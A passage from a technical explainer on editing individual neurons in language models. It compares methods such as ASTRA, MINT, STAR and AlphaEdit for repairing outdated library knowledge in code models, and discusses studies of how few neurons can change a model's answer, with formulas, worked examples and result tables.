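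The preference for late layers comes partly from the score, which counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output and so undervalues early neurons that work through later layers. Ashuach and colleagues instead select a layer if the unwanted token ranks high enough when they read the layer's own output as a prediction.

Gu and colleagues select ASTRA's layers and neurons once, before the first patch. Patching changes the scores, and after one round about 5% to 9% of the top-scored neurons would be different. Reselecting after each round would keep adding neurons, so they reuse the original set and adjust those neurons' outputs.

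### Three scores with the same patch

The low overlap leaves open whether a better score leads to better repairs. To test this, Gu and colleagues kept ASTRA's patch calculation and the permitted number of neurons the same and changed only the score. They compared ASTRA's score with input × gradient, where f was the loss on the correct answer, and with the contrastive gradient, which multiplies the activation by the gradient of the lead. After each repair, the model wrote a complete program in response to a differently worded prompt. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all their tests:

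| Model and language | No repair | Input × gradient | Contrastive gradient | ASTRA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.2 | 29.8 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 5.1 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 13.5 | 25.0 | 27.9 | 61.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 34.7 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 15.4 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 46.2 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 28.4 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 80.5 |

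ASTRA's score was significantly better than both alternatives in three of the six rows: both languages for OpenCoder, and Rust for MiniCPM5. For OxCoder, the choice of score made no significant difference in either language, though both gradient scores did slightly better on Rust. Every score improved on the unrepaired model by at least 11 percentage points in every row.

ASTRA's score did best even though most of its top neurons aren't natural carriers. Gu and colleagues attribute this to its smaller patches. With ASTRA's score, the typical patch changed a write vector by 7% to 24% of its length, compared with 9% to 55% for the gradient scores. ASTRA calculates its patches from the direct-contribution formula, and a larger patch makes later layers respond more in ways the formula leaves out. The gradient scores also favor neurons that work through those later layers, which doesn't help a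 patch calculated for the direct path.

This fits OpenCoder, where the gradient scores led to the largest patches and the largest losses. It doesn't fit OxCoder, where patches of 19% to 30% did no significant harm, or MiniCPM5, where patches of about 10% came with a significant loss on Rust. The comparison also left out choosing neurons at random and choosing them by activation alone. Activation alone would have been the most useful baseline, because activation is the only factor that the score and the effect of a patch share. Without that baseline, one can't tell how much the write vector's direction adds to the choice.

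### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar mismatch between whole layers in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which tested whether the best layer to edit is the one that carries the fact. They located 652 facts in GPT-J by causal tracing. This method first adds random noise to the subject of a prompt. In an example about the Space Needle, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original outputs of a few neighboring MLP layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

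They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, a 2022 method that edits the output matrix of a single MLP layer. They repeated the edit at nine layers and measured the new answer's gain in probability as a share of the largest possible gain. A score above 50% guarantees that the new answer ranks first.

Tracing where a fact is stored did little to predict which layers were best to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

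These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from that layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing the correct answer without installing a new one. In these tests, success depended on more than the choice of layer, yet tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Tracing was therefore no better at predicting where edits would erase an answer than where they would replace it.

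Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. The study used short factual prompts and two older models. It edited whole layers, so it can't show whether the choice of neurons within a layer matters. ASTRA's results concern neurons. The overlap figures only compare two lists, but the comparison of scores measures success and shows that the choice of neurons can matter a great deal in one model and hardly at all in another.

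The edits in ROME and ASTRA also act at different positions in the text, which helps explain why ROME uses early layers and ASTRA uses late ones. ROME targets the last token of the subject, so attention in later layers has to carry the change to the position where the model predicts the answer. ASTRA directly changes what neurons write at that position.

The quality of an edit can also determine whether its location appears to matter. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this for attention heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested an existing method for making the model's answers more truthful, which adds a fixed vector to the output of the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activity best distinguishes true answers from false ones. With the original vectors, editing these heads worked far better than editing random ones. When Wang and Veitch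 instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads were often just as good. They then trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as an edit to all the heads together, although none of the five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and heads are much larger than neurons, so the result may not carry over to making a particular token the top prediction. But it matches what happened with random neurons in MINT, where a patch of adjustable strength could fix the error almost wherever it was applied. It also suggests caution about the comparison of scores in OpenCoder. ASTRA's neurons did better there with patches calculated ASTRA's way, and a different calculation might get better results from the neurons selected by gradient score.

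## Calculating what the chosen neurons should write

Once an editor has chosen the neurons, the remaining problem is which vector δ to add to each write vector. By the earlier formula for weight edits, the effect on the target's lead over the produced token is

change in lead = a × (δ · c) / s, where c = u_y − u_p

Here c is the target token's output direction minus the produced token's. Many different patches can satisfy this one condition, because a patch has thousands of coordinates. A patch can be longer than necessary, or have components perpendicular to c, which don't affect the target's lead over the produced token but still change other tokens' logits. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding and added eight times the new one's, regardless of how active the neuron was or how far behind the new answer was. Later methods calculated the amounts instead of fixing them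 in advance.

### Stepping from one token toward another

For MINT, Gu and colleagues first calculate a vector to represent each token. This vector is the final state whose logits come closest to 1 for that token and 0 for every other token, and they calculate it using the pseudoinverse of the matrix that produces the logits. It differs from the token's output direction. A final state along the output direction of "coffee" also gives "tea" a high logit, which the pseudoinverse offsets as far as the number of dimensions allows.

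They then subtract the produced token's vector from the target's and scale the result to length one. With q for this unit vector, the patched neuron has

new write vector = (w + αq) / (1 + α)

For each neuron, MINT sets the coefficient α to the smallest value that maximizes the target's probability. Dividing by 1 + α makes the new write vector a weighted average of the old one and q, so the patch also weakens whatever the neuron wrote before. At α = 1, half of the old write vector remains. Because of this averaging, the neuron's output approaches its activation times q as α grows, so a larger α can make up for a weak activation only up to that limit.

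Gu and colleagues tried two simpler patches. One moves the neuron toward the target's vector without subtracting the produced token's. The other adds the whole of q with no coefficient. The table gives the increase in accuracy on related prompts, in percentage points:

| Patch | CodeGen-2B | StarCoder2-3B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 67.5 | 47.6 | 27.3 |
| Toward the target only | 53.3 | 40.7 | 20.3 |
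| No coefficient | 89.2 | 76.2 | 43.8 |

Leaving out the produced token made the patch worse in all three models, so moving away from that token helps in addition to moving toward the new one. The patch without a coefficient corrected more related prompts than any other version, but it also changed more unrelated predictions.

STAR uses the same direction and divides it among the neurons of a layer. Gu and colleagues look for patches that together make the layer write q, which means that the sum of a_j × δ_j over all neurons j has to equal q. Many sets of patches do this, and the smallest is

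δ_j = a_j × q / (sum of all squared activations)

Each neuron's patch is proportional to its activation. If two neurons have activations of 3 and −1, their patches are 0.3q and −0.1q, which add 0.9q and 0.1q to the residual stream. The second neuron's patch is reversed because its activation is negative, so its contribution still points in the direction of q.

STAR doesn't write this solution into the model directly but uses it to guide a short training run of at most ten steps. At each step, the gradient of the loss determines whether a weight goes up or down, and the calculated patch determines how far:

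change in a weight = −0.01 × (sign of its gradient) × (size of its entry in the calculated patch)

Where the two disagree about a sign, STAR follows the gradient. The final patch can therefore point in a somewhat different direction from q.

Gu and colleagues compared STAR with plain gradient descent, running each for ten steps. They repaired CodeLlama-7B on short bash commands and tested it on the same ones. The share of correct tokens rose from 55.7% to 81.0% with gradient descent and to 94.6% with STAR. In OpenCoder-8B, both methods reached 99.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the formula's effect, because gradient descent changed every neuron in the layers, while STAR changed only selected ones. But the tie in OpenCoder-8B suggests that ordinary gradients already provide much of the formula's benefit.

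### What a gradient step writes

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, worked out why. Gradient descent starts from nothing but the target and a loss. Yet if one ignores normalization and later layers, a gradient step at the final position changes a neuron's write vector by

δ = η × a × [(1 − p_y) × u_y − Σ p_k × u_k]

where η is the step size, p_y is the target's probability, and the sum runs over every other token k. The step adds the target's output direction and subtracts each of the others in proportion to its probability. The produced token has the highest probability, so the step subtracts its direction most strongly.

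The activation a appears in this formula just as it does in STAR's. When the model runs again on the same prompt, the neuron multiplies the patch by a again, so the total effect is proportional to a², which is positive even when the activation is negative.

The derivation is exact only for the last MLP layer. To test how well it holds in other layers, Katz and colleagues took 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs factual prompts with false target answers. They calculated one gradient step per prompt in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B models and read each update as a ranking of the vocabulary. In most layers, the update at the last position promoted the target more than nearly every other token. It also demoted the model's original answer, though less strongly and mainly in later layers. For the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", with "Paris" as the target, the update to Llama promoted "Paris"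 and demoted "Barcelona", the model's first choice, and "Argentina", its second.

Gradient descent also acts at positions before the last one. In GPT-2 XL, the largest updates were at the last token in roughly the second quarter of the layers and at the subject's tokens in the first layers. An update to the subject's tokens has to reach the answer through attention, as in ROME, and none of the formulas for single neurons covers this route.

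Katz and colleagues also tried a shortcut that needs no gradient. They changed one layer of GPT-2 XL by adding only the target's direction, multiplied by each neuron's activation and a fixed step size:

δ_j = η × a_j × u_y

On 1,000 CounterFact prompts, this shortcut ranked the new answer's first token highest about as often as established methods did, so an editor can make a token the top prediction on the edited prompt without subtracting anything. Its edits carried over to paraphrases less well than ROME's. MINT's target-only patch had similarly weak results on related prompts. But ROME differs from the shortcut in many other ways, so comparing the two doesn't show that the missing subtraction caused the weaker results on paraphrases.

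### The smallest edit that reaches a required lead

A gradient gives the direction of the change but not its size. The step size η is therefore a guess, and the right value depends on how far the target is behind the top-ranked prediction and how active the neurons are.

One way to limit a patch is to penalize its length. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, did this for two models that describe images, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They took the neurons that contributed most to one noun in a caption and rewrote them to produce another noun. For each neuron, they used gradient descent to reduce

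loss = a × (w + δ) · (u_p − u_y) + β × |δ|

The first term is the neuron's contribution to the produced token's lead over the target, without the scale. The second is the length of the patch times a penalty weight β. Once the activation is known, the calculation needs no further runs of the model.

In their main example, Pan and colleagues used a photograph of a white cat asleep in a tree. They replaced "cat" with five other nouns in turn, and all five appeared in the captions of both models. InstructBLIP described "a white clock sleeping in a tree". LLaVA's caption for the same target repeated the word "clock" and made little sense. The team gives examples but no success rate, and notes that the method handles only single-token words.

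The loss has a mathematical flaw. If a patch points in the most effective direction and has length ℓ, it changes the loss by

ℓ × (β − |a| × |c|)

If β is larger than |a| × |c|, the best patch is zero. If β is smaller, a longer patch always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the patch's length depends on the learning rate and when gradient descent stops. Penalizing the squared length would give a definite answer, δ = a × c / (2β), but the editor would still have to guess which β produces the desired lead.

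It is simpler to fix the lead and minimize the length. Let γ be the shortfall, meaning the required lead minus the current one. Any part of δ at right angles to c makes the patch longer without affecting the lead, so the shortest patch is a multiple of c. The required change in the lead determines which multiple:

δ = γ × s × c / (a × |c|²)

The length of the patch is proportional to how far the target falls short and inversely proportional to the neuron's activation.

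A small example with two coordinates and three tokens shows how this works. The output directions are P = (2, 0) for the produced token, T = (0, 2) for the target and U = (0.8, 1.6) for a third token. The final state is (1, 0.6), the scale is fixed at 1, one neuron has an activation of 2, and the required lead is 0.2.

| Token | Logit before | After the first edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
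| P | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| T | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.16 |
| U | 1.76 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

T starts 0.8 behind P, so its shortfall is 1. The difference between their directions is c = (−2, 2), and its squared length is 8. The smallest patch is therefore

δ = 1 × (−2, 2) / (2 × 8) = (−0.125, 0.125)

The neuron's activation is 2, so the edit moves the final state by (−0.25, 0.25) to (0.75, 0.85). T now leads P, the old answer, by exactly 0.2, as required, but U ranks first. U was already ahead of T before the edit, and the edit raised U's score too because U's direction is close to T's.

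A second round compares T with U. T is 0.26 behind, which makes the shortfall 0.46. The difference in directions is now c = (−0.8, 0.4), with a squared length of 0.8, and the patch is

δ = 0.46 × (−0.8, 0.4) / (2 × 0.8) = (−0.23, 0.115)

This moves the final state to (0.29, 1.08). T leads U by 0.2 and P by 1.58, so it finally ranks first.

Each patch is calculated against only one rival, so an editor has to find the strongest rival again after every change. In this example, a single patch of (−0.38, 0.19), aimed at U from the start, would have beaten both rivals and been very slightly shorter than the two rounds combined. But P had the higher logit at first, so it was the obvious token to aim at.

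A gradient step would have countered U immediately. The three tokens start with probabilities of 45% (P), 20% (T) and 35% (U), so the step adds 0.80 × T and subtracts 0.45 × P and 0.35 × U. This helps when several tokens have similar probabilities, but the gradient doesn't show how long the step should be.

### Disturbing other tokens less

ASTRA follows the same procedure as the example, with two refinements. The first concerns the direction. The shortest patch isn't necessarily the one that disturbs the other tokens least, because a short move in the residual stream can shift many logits at once. Gu and colleagues therefore look for the vector d that raises the lead by one unit, before division by the scale, with the smallest total squared change in all the logits:

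d = G⁻¹c / (c · G⁻¹c)

The matrix G is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of each output direction multiplied by its own transpose. It measures how strongly the logits as a group respond to a move in a given direction.

In the three-token example, using d in the first round would have raised U by 0.12 instead of 0.20. U would still have ranked first, so the better direction doesn't remove the need to check again.

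For a single wrong token, d points in essentially the same direction as the vector that MINT and STAR use, since it is proportional to the difference between the two tokens' pseudoinverse vectors. ASTRA differs in using the shortfall to calculate the distance.

The second refinement concerns how the neurons share the work. For a single wrong token, ASTRA gives neuron j the patch

δ_j = λ × D_j × a_j × d

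where λ is a common strength. The weight D_j is one divided by the neuron's average squared activation on 32 unrelated prompts. Suppose two neurons both fire at 2 on the prompt under repair, but one typically fires at 0.5 on other text and the other at 2. Their weights are 4 and 0.25, so the first neuron supplies 16/17 of the correction, or about 94%. The patch then has less effect on text that has nothing to do with the error.

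### Correcting many tokens at once

A model with outdated knowledge can mispredict several tokens in a program. Each neuron has only one write vector for all these positions, so its patch has to suit all of them.

ASTRA first finds the positions that need correcting. It runs the model with teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token of the reference answer with the correct earlier tokens in place, so an early mistake doesn't cause later ones. A token counts as failing if its lead over the highest-scoring alternative is less than five logits, even if it already ranks first.

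ASTRA does this for four versions of the prompt with the same content: the original, a document with headings, a narrative and a one-sentence instruction. ASTRA counts a token four times if it fails in all four versions. The average repair had between 85 and 293 failing tokens, depending on the model and the programming language.

Each failing token t has its own shortfall γ_t, scale s_t, direction c_t and activations a_jt. It also adds one requirement:

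sum over neurons j of a_jt × (c_t · δ_j) / s_t = γ_t

There are far fewer requirements than weights to change, so many patches satisfy them all. ASTRA chooses the one with the smallest total change, weighted to protect unrelated text. In this patch, each neuron receives a mixture of the directions d_u for all the failing tokens u:

δ_j = D_j × Σ λ_u × a_ju × d_u

The strengths λ_u are the only unknowns. Substituting the patch into the requirements gives one linear equation per failing token:

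Σ A_tu × λ_u = γ_t

with

A_tu = (c_t · d_u) / s_t × (sum over neurons j of D_j × a_jt × a_ju)

A_tu is how much one unit of correction for token u changes the lead of token t. It is large when the same neurons are active at both positions and the direction written for u affects the lead at t. A computer can solve a few hundred such equations almost instantly. Two wordings of the same prompt can produce nearly identical equations, which would make the solution unstable, so Gu and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of A.

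The numbers A_tu for different tokens explain why correcting tokens one by one works badly. Suppose a closing parenthesis has to overtake a comma at one position, and a comma has to overtake a closing parenthesis at another. Two neurons are available, with these invented activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the parenthesis should win | 1 | 0 |
| Where the comma should win | 0.6 | 0.8 |

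Suppose the scale, the protective weights and both shortfalls all equal 1. The two corrections point in opposite directions, and the overlap in activations is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so each unit of correction at one position removes 0.6 units at the other.

Correcting the parenthesis first raises its lead by 1 and lowers the comma's lead by 0.6. The comma's lead must now rise by 1.6, but raising it that much lowers the parenthesis's lead by 0.96, which undoes almost all of the first correction.

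The joint solution sets both strengths to 2.5. Each lead gains 2.5 from its own correction and loses 1.5 to the other, for a net gain of exactly 1. If d is the direction that favors the parenthesis, neuron 1 receives the patch d and neuron 2 receives −2d. At the first position, only neuron 1 is active, and the parenthesis gains 1. At the second position, the two neurons together contribute 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which favors the comma by 1.

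The two neurons get different patches, as also happens in real repairs. When Gu and colleagues calculated patches for all the neurons in the selected layers, the patches for the 32 most useful neurons in a layer were almost at right angles to one another, with an average cosine of at most 0.009 in absolute value for every model and language. A rule that moves every neuron in the same direction, as MINT and STAR do for a single token, couldn't produce such patches.

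After each patch, ASTRA solves a new system for the tokens that still fail, using their current rivals and shortfalls. It does this for at most ten rounds.

### Evidence for solving jointly

An example from the STAR experiments shows the interference in a real model. StarCoder2-7B wrote `script/to/script.sh` in a bash command that should have contained `path/to/job.sh`. MINT corrected the second "script" to "job", but also changed the first one to "job". STAR, trained on all the errors together, produced the same `job/to/job.sh`, while plain gradient descent on all of them got the path right. Both STAR and gradient descent add up the losses for the different tokens, but neither calculates how strong each correction must be to offset the others.

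Even so, training on several errors together usually helped. For StarCoder2-7B on bash commands, 80.7% of tokens were correct after repair when STAR handled the errors one after another, and 99.0% when it handled them together. The exception was CodeLlama-7B on assembly code, where the share fell from 91.4% to 88.3%. Gu and colleagues suggest that a patch calculated for many errors at once becomes inaccurate sooner as the weights change.

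The most direct test is an ablation of ASTRA, an experiment that changes one component and leaves the rest alone. Gu and colleagues replaced the joint solution with one that corrects the failing tokens one after another. They ran it on a third of their test tasks and recorded the percentage of programs that passed all their tests:

| Model and language | No repair | One token at a time | Joint solution |
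|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.2 | 9.1 | 37.0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 5.1 | 27.5 | 74.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 13.5 | 26.0 | 61.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 34.7 | 56.4 | 89.0 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 15.4 | 18.3 | 46.2 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 28.4 | 47.5 | 80.5 |

Correcting tokens one at a time instead of jointly lowered ASTRA's pass rate over all tasks by 34.2 percentage points, more than any other change tested. In two of the three Python rows, the model then did only two or three points better than with no repair. At about 32% overall, ASTRA would also have been well behind STAR, which passed 46.8% of the same tasks.

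In the two-neuron example, alternating between the positions would eventually work, since each further cycle reduces the shortfall to 36% of its previous size. Hundreds of tokens require many more corrections to be reconciled, and each change to the weights also alters how later layers respond. These two difficulties probably explain why the loss is so large in practice.

Two other ablations changed the requirements rather than the method of solving them. Lowering the required lead from five logits to one hurt performance almost as much as dropping the joint solution. Using only the original wording of the prompt lowered performance by 6.5 points, even though the other three wordings contain no new information.

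### ASTRA against other repair methods

For the main comparison, Gu and colleagues used the same three models on 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks, each requiring a library function that has changed. The repair method receives a description of the change and a reference solution. The repaired model must then write a program from a prompt that doesn't mention the change. Every repair starts from the original weights, so the results measure how well single repairs work, not how repairs accumulate.

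Besides STAR, the comparison included LowRank, which trains a small add-on to the MLP output matrices for ten steps, and AlphaEdit, which descends from ROME. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, designed their method to change a fact without disturbing others. They collect a layer's activations on 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the patterns that these activations hardly ever form. Before calculating a patch, AlphaEdit removes everything else from the layer's activations on the new fact. For a single fact, their general solution reduces to

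δ_j = r × ã_j / (1 + Σ ã_i²)

where r is the difference between the output the layer should produce and its current output, and ã_j is what remains of neuron j's activation. On the protected facts, the patches of different neurons almost cancel out, so the layer's output hardly changes.

ASTRA's protective weight is a simplified version of this idea. It can reduce the patch on a neuron that is often active elsewhere, but because it treats each neuron separately, it can't make two such neurons cancel each other. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B and then tested the edited facts. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of them, compared with 65.65% for MEMIT, the earlier method it builds on.

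The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all their tests in the main comparison:

| Model and language | No repair | AlphaEdit | STAR | LowRank | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.4 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 7.7 | 40.2 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 6.2 | 26.4 | 45.2 | 11.6 | 77.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 17.4 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 23.5 | 61.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 37.1 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 52.4 | 90.8 |
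| OxCoder-9B, Python | 20.3 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 32.5 | 62.9 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 82.8 |
| Average | 20.1 | 38.7 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 66.7 |

ASTRA had the highest score in all six rows, and its lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant in five. The exception was OxCoder-9B on Python, where it was about level with STAR and LowRank. Gu and colleagues point out that programs can also fail because of mistakes in their logic, which repairing library knowledge wouldn't fix. In this case, all three methods may have come close to the limit of what such repairs can achieve.

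The comparison favors ASTRA in some ways, because Gu and colleagues chose its settings on an eighth of the tasks, using the two larger models, and left the other methods at their defaults. But leaving out those tasks hardly changes the averages, which become 65.9% for ASTRA and 47.8% for STAR. ASTRA also led STAR by an average of 23.5 points on MiniCPM5-1B, which was not used to choose the settings, compared with 15.6 points on the two larger models together.

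ASTRA also fits four wordings of the prompt, while the other methods use one. With a single wording, it still passed 59.3% of tasks in the smaller test set, compared with STAR's 46.8%, so the extra wordings account for only part of the difference. AlphaEdit's low scores are harder to interpret because it corrects the output at a single position, which suits a short fact better than a whole program.

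The remaining errors in the Rust programs help show whether an edit made the model use the new function or only stopped it from using the old one. In the second case, the model can write a program that avoids the required function. LowRank had this effect on MiniCPM5-1B. It lowered the share of programs that failed to compile from 55.2% to 41.5%, but raised the share that avoided the required function from 36.3% to 45.2%. ASTRA lowered both, to 15.1% and 3.4%.

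ASTRA's advantage was also greatest for functions that had been unstable or missing in earlier versions of the library, where the unrepaired models passed only 13.0% of the tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that a patch can introduce a new function, not only switch the model between two forms it has already learned. But the repair prompt and the reference solution both spell out the new function, and a model's training data may have included an unstable version of it. The result is good evidence that ASTRA can make a model produce a sequence of tokens it rarely produced before, but weaker evidence that the function was new to the model.

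## How many neurons it takes

ASTRA spreads each correction over many neurons, but Arora and colleagues could switch "Austin" to "Texas" with a single "say a capital" neuron. Other published counts run from one neuron to more than a hundred. Much of this variation probably comes from how researchers edited the neurons and how far ahead the original answer was.

The best-known recent count is 18 neurons, from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argues that most neurons have one main job. In one demonstration, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the film's villain. Cammarata traced which neurons contributed to this answer, picked out a "Lion King" group of 18 and removed them, and the model then answered "Simba", the film's hero. The probability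 of "Scar" was 0.24 after removing this group and 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers.

At a probability of 0.91, "Scar" leads every other token by at least 2.3 nats, because none of them can have a probability above 0.09. Removing the group therefore reduced the lead over "Simba" by more than 2.3 nats. Eighteen neurons could account for a change of that size by contributing an average of only 0.13 nats each, though some may have contributed far more and others nothing. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, points out that Cammarata did not report how the neurons were removed, why 18 were chosen or what happened when fewer were removed.

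### Testing every subset of a group

Yavuz studied three smaller models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using 20 two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, the model has to get from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. All three models knew nearly every step but combined the steps correctly for only about half of the questions. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, so "Simba" is a natural runner-up to "Scar".

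Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly with a lead of at least one logit over the intermediate answer. This left 11 questions for Qwen, 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma, for a total of 32 cases. For each case, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, six by their measured effect on the lead and six by a gradient estimate, and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The copied activations can be stronger than the original ones, so this activation intervention isn't the same as removing the neurons.

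Changing all 12 neurons put the intermediate answer ahead of the correct one in 28 of the 32 cases. When the models wrote out their answers, 26 began with the intermediate answer. Changing 12 random neurons from the same layers never put the intermediate answer ahead.

A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. The table shows how many neurons the smallest successful subset contained in each of the 28 cases:

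| Fewest neurons needed | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One or two neurons were enough in half of the cases. The Lion King question was harder than most, and the smallest sets found for it had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. These numbers are upper limits, because a smaller set might exist among the neurons that Yavuz didn't select. Cammarata's 18 is an upper limit for the same reason.

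In 17 of the 28 cases, Yavuz also found two successful subsets with no neuron in common. Finding a small group that changes an answer therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on that group in particular. Yavuz found such pairs in 13 of the 15 cases where the original lead was below four logits, or odds of about 55 to one, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Even the full group failed in four cases, all with leads of at least 4.6 logits.

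Yavuz chose the four-logit cutoff after seeing the Qwen results, so the exact split is exploratory. The separate subsets passed only the test of which answer had the higher logit. Yavuz had Qwen write out its answer to the Lion King question for four of the four-neuron subsets. All four produced "Simba", but they shared the same two neurons.

### Why the starting lead matters so much

Addition explains most of this pattern. Suppose six neurons contribute 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 logits to the produced token's lead over one rival token, and removing a neuron subtracts exactly its contribution. Removing all six then reduces the lead by 2.3 logits.

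| Starting lead | Fewest neurons to remove | Would removing only the others also work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes, they contribute 1.1 |
| 2 | 5 | No, the last one contributes 0.2 |
| 2.5 | Removing all six isn't enough | No |

Doubling the top prediction's lead from 1 to 2 raises the number of neurons needed from two to five, because the strongest neurons are edited first and each additional one contributes less. Two non-overlapping sets of neurons can each change the prediction only if the whole group contributes more than twice the lead.

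In the real models, the neurons' effects added up with diminishing returns, and a subset typically changed the lead by about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects. This probably made separate subsets easier to find than in the example, since half of a group then tends to produce more than half of the group's effect. The full group typically changed the lead by 1.5 to 1.9 times the lead's original size. If effects had added exactly, that would rarely have been enough for two separate subsets.

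The threshold for success matters as much as the starting point. Yavuz counted any positive lead for the intermediate answer as a success, whereas Gu and colleagues required a lead of five logits for a repair. Suppose the correct answer starts four logits ahead and editing a group of neurons shifts the lead by 1.5 times that amount, or six logits. The intermediate answer ends up two logits ahead, which meets Yavuz's threshold, but a five-logit lead would require a shift of nine.

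### Displacing "Scar" or installing "Simba"

Copying activations from the simpler question raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. Yavuz also selected a second group of 12 neurons for each question, based on the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing these lowered the correct answer's logit by 5.4 but raised the intermediate answer's by only 2.7, and by 0.5 in Qwen. Zeroing therefore worked mainly by weakening the correct answer, so the rest of the model determines which answer replaces it.

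One of the Qwen examples shows the difference. The model correctly answered "Italy" when asked for the country where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born. With the copied activations, its answer began with "Leonardo", the intermediate step. With the second group zeroed, it answered "France".

Even the copied activations worked partly by disruption. When Yavuz took them from a two-step question unrelated to "Simba" or "Leonardo", the lead still fell by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model, which is often almost enough to reverse the ranking. A small number of neurons can therefore be enough to displace an answer even when they do little to support a particular replacement.

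Each group of 12 neurons was specific to its question. Its 4,096 subsets ranked almost exactly the same when the question was reworded. But the same 12 neurons lowered the lead by a median of only 9% to 18% on a different question, with activations copied from that question's own first step, so an editor would have to search again for each new fact.

### A group that passed the wrong test

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why comparing a group with random neurons isn't enough. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two lettered options, such as Paris and Stockholm, and the model answered with a letter. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in layers 14 and 21 by the effect of setting their activations to zero.

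Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the correct letter's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of zeroing each neuron alone added up to almost exactly the combined effect, and the same neurons also mattered on reworded questions. On ten new questions, zeroing them lowered the lead by 24%. By the usual standards, the search for the neurons behind the model's knowledge of capitals looks successful.

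But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions left the lead almost unchanged. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the two options. The group supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, perhaps to handle this question format. There was no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris or any other capital.

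Comparing the selected neurons with random ones tests whether the group matters more than an arbitrary one. Cammarata made this comparison for the Lion King group. A second control, which replaces the group's activations with those from a similar question, tests whether the group matters because of the content of this particular question. For the Lion King group, that would mean giving the 18 neurons the activations they have on a riddle about another film.

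None of the group's 4,096 subsets reduced the lead by even half, so none came close to changing an answer.

Yavuz calls the results pilot-scale. The models have between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and Cammarata's 32-billion-parameter model did not fit in the available memory. The interventions changed only the last token of the prompt, and the two-step experiments drew only one random group for each question. The selection favored neurons that are strong individually, so it could have missed neurons that work only in combination. Limited numerical precision caused errors of up to half a logit in the two-step experiments, enough to affect cases near the threshold. These limitations don't undermine the finding that small and separate sets exist, but they make the exact counts a poor guide to larger models.

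### One neuron, five or a hundred

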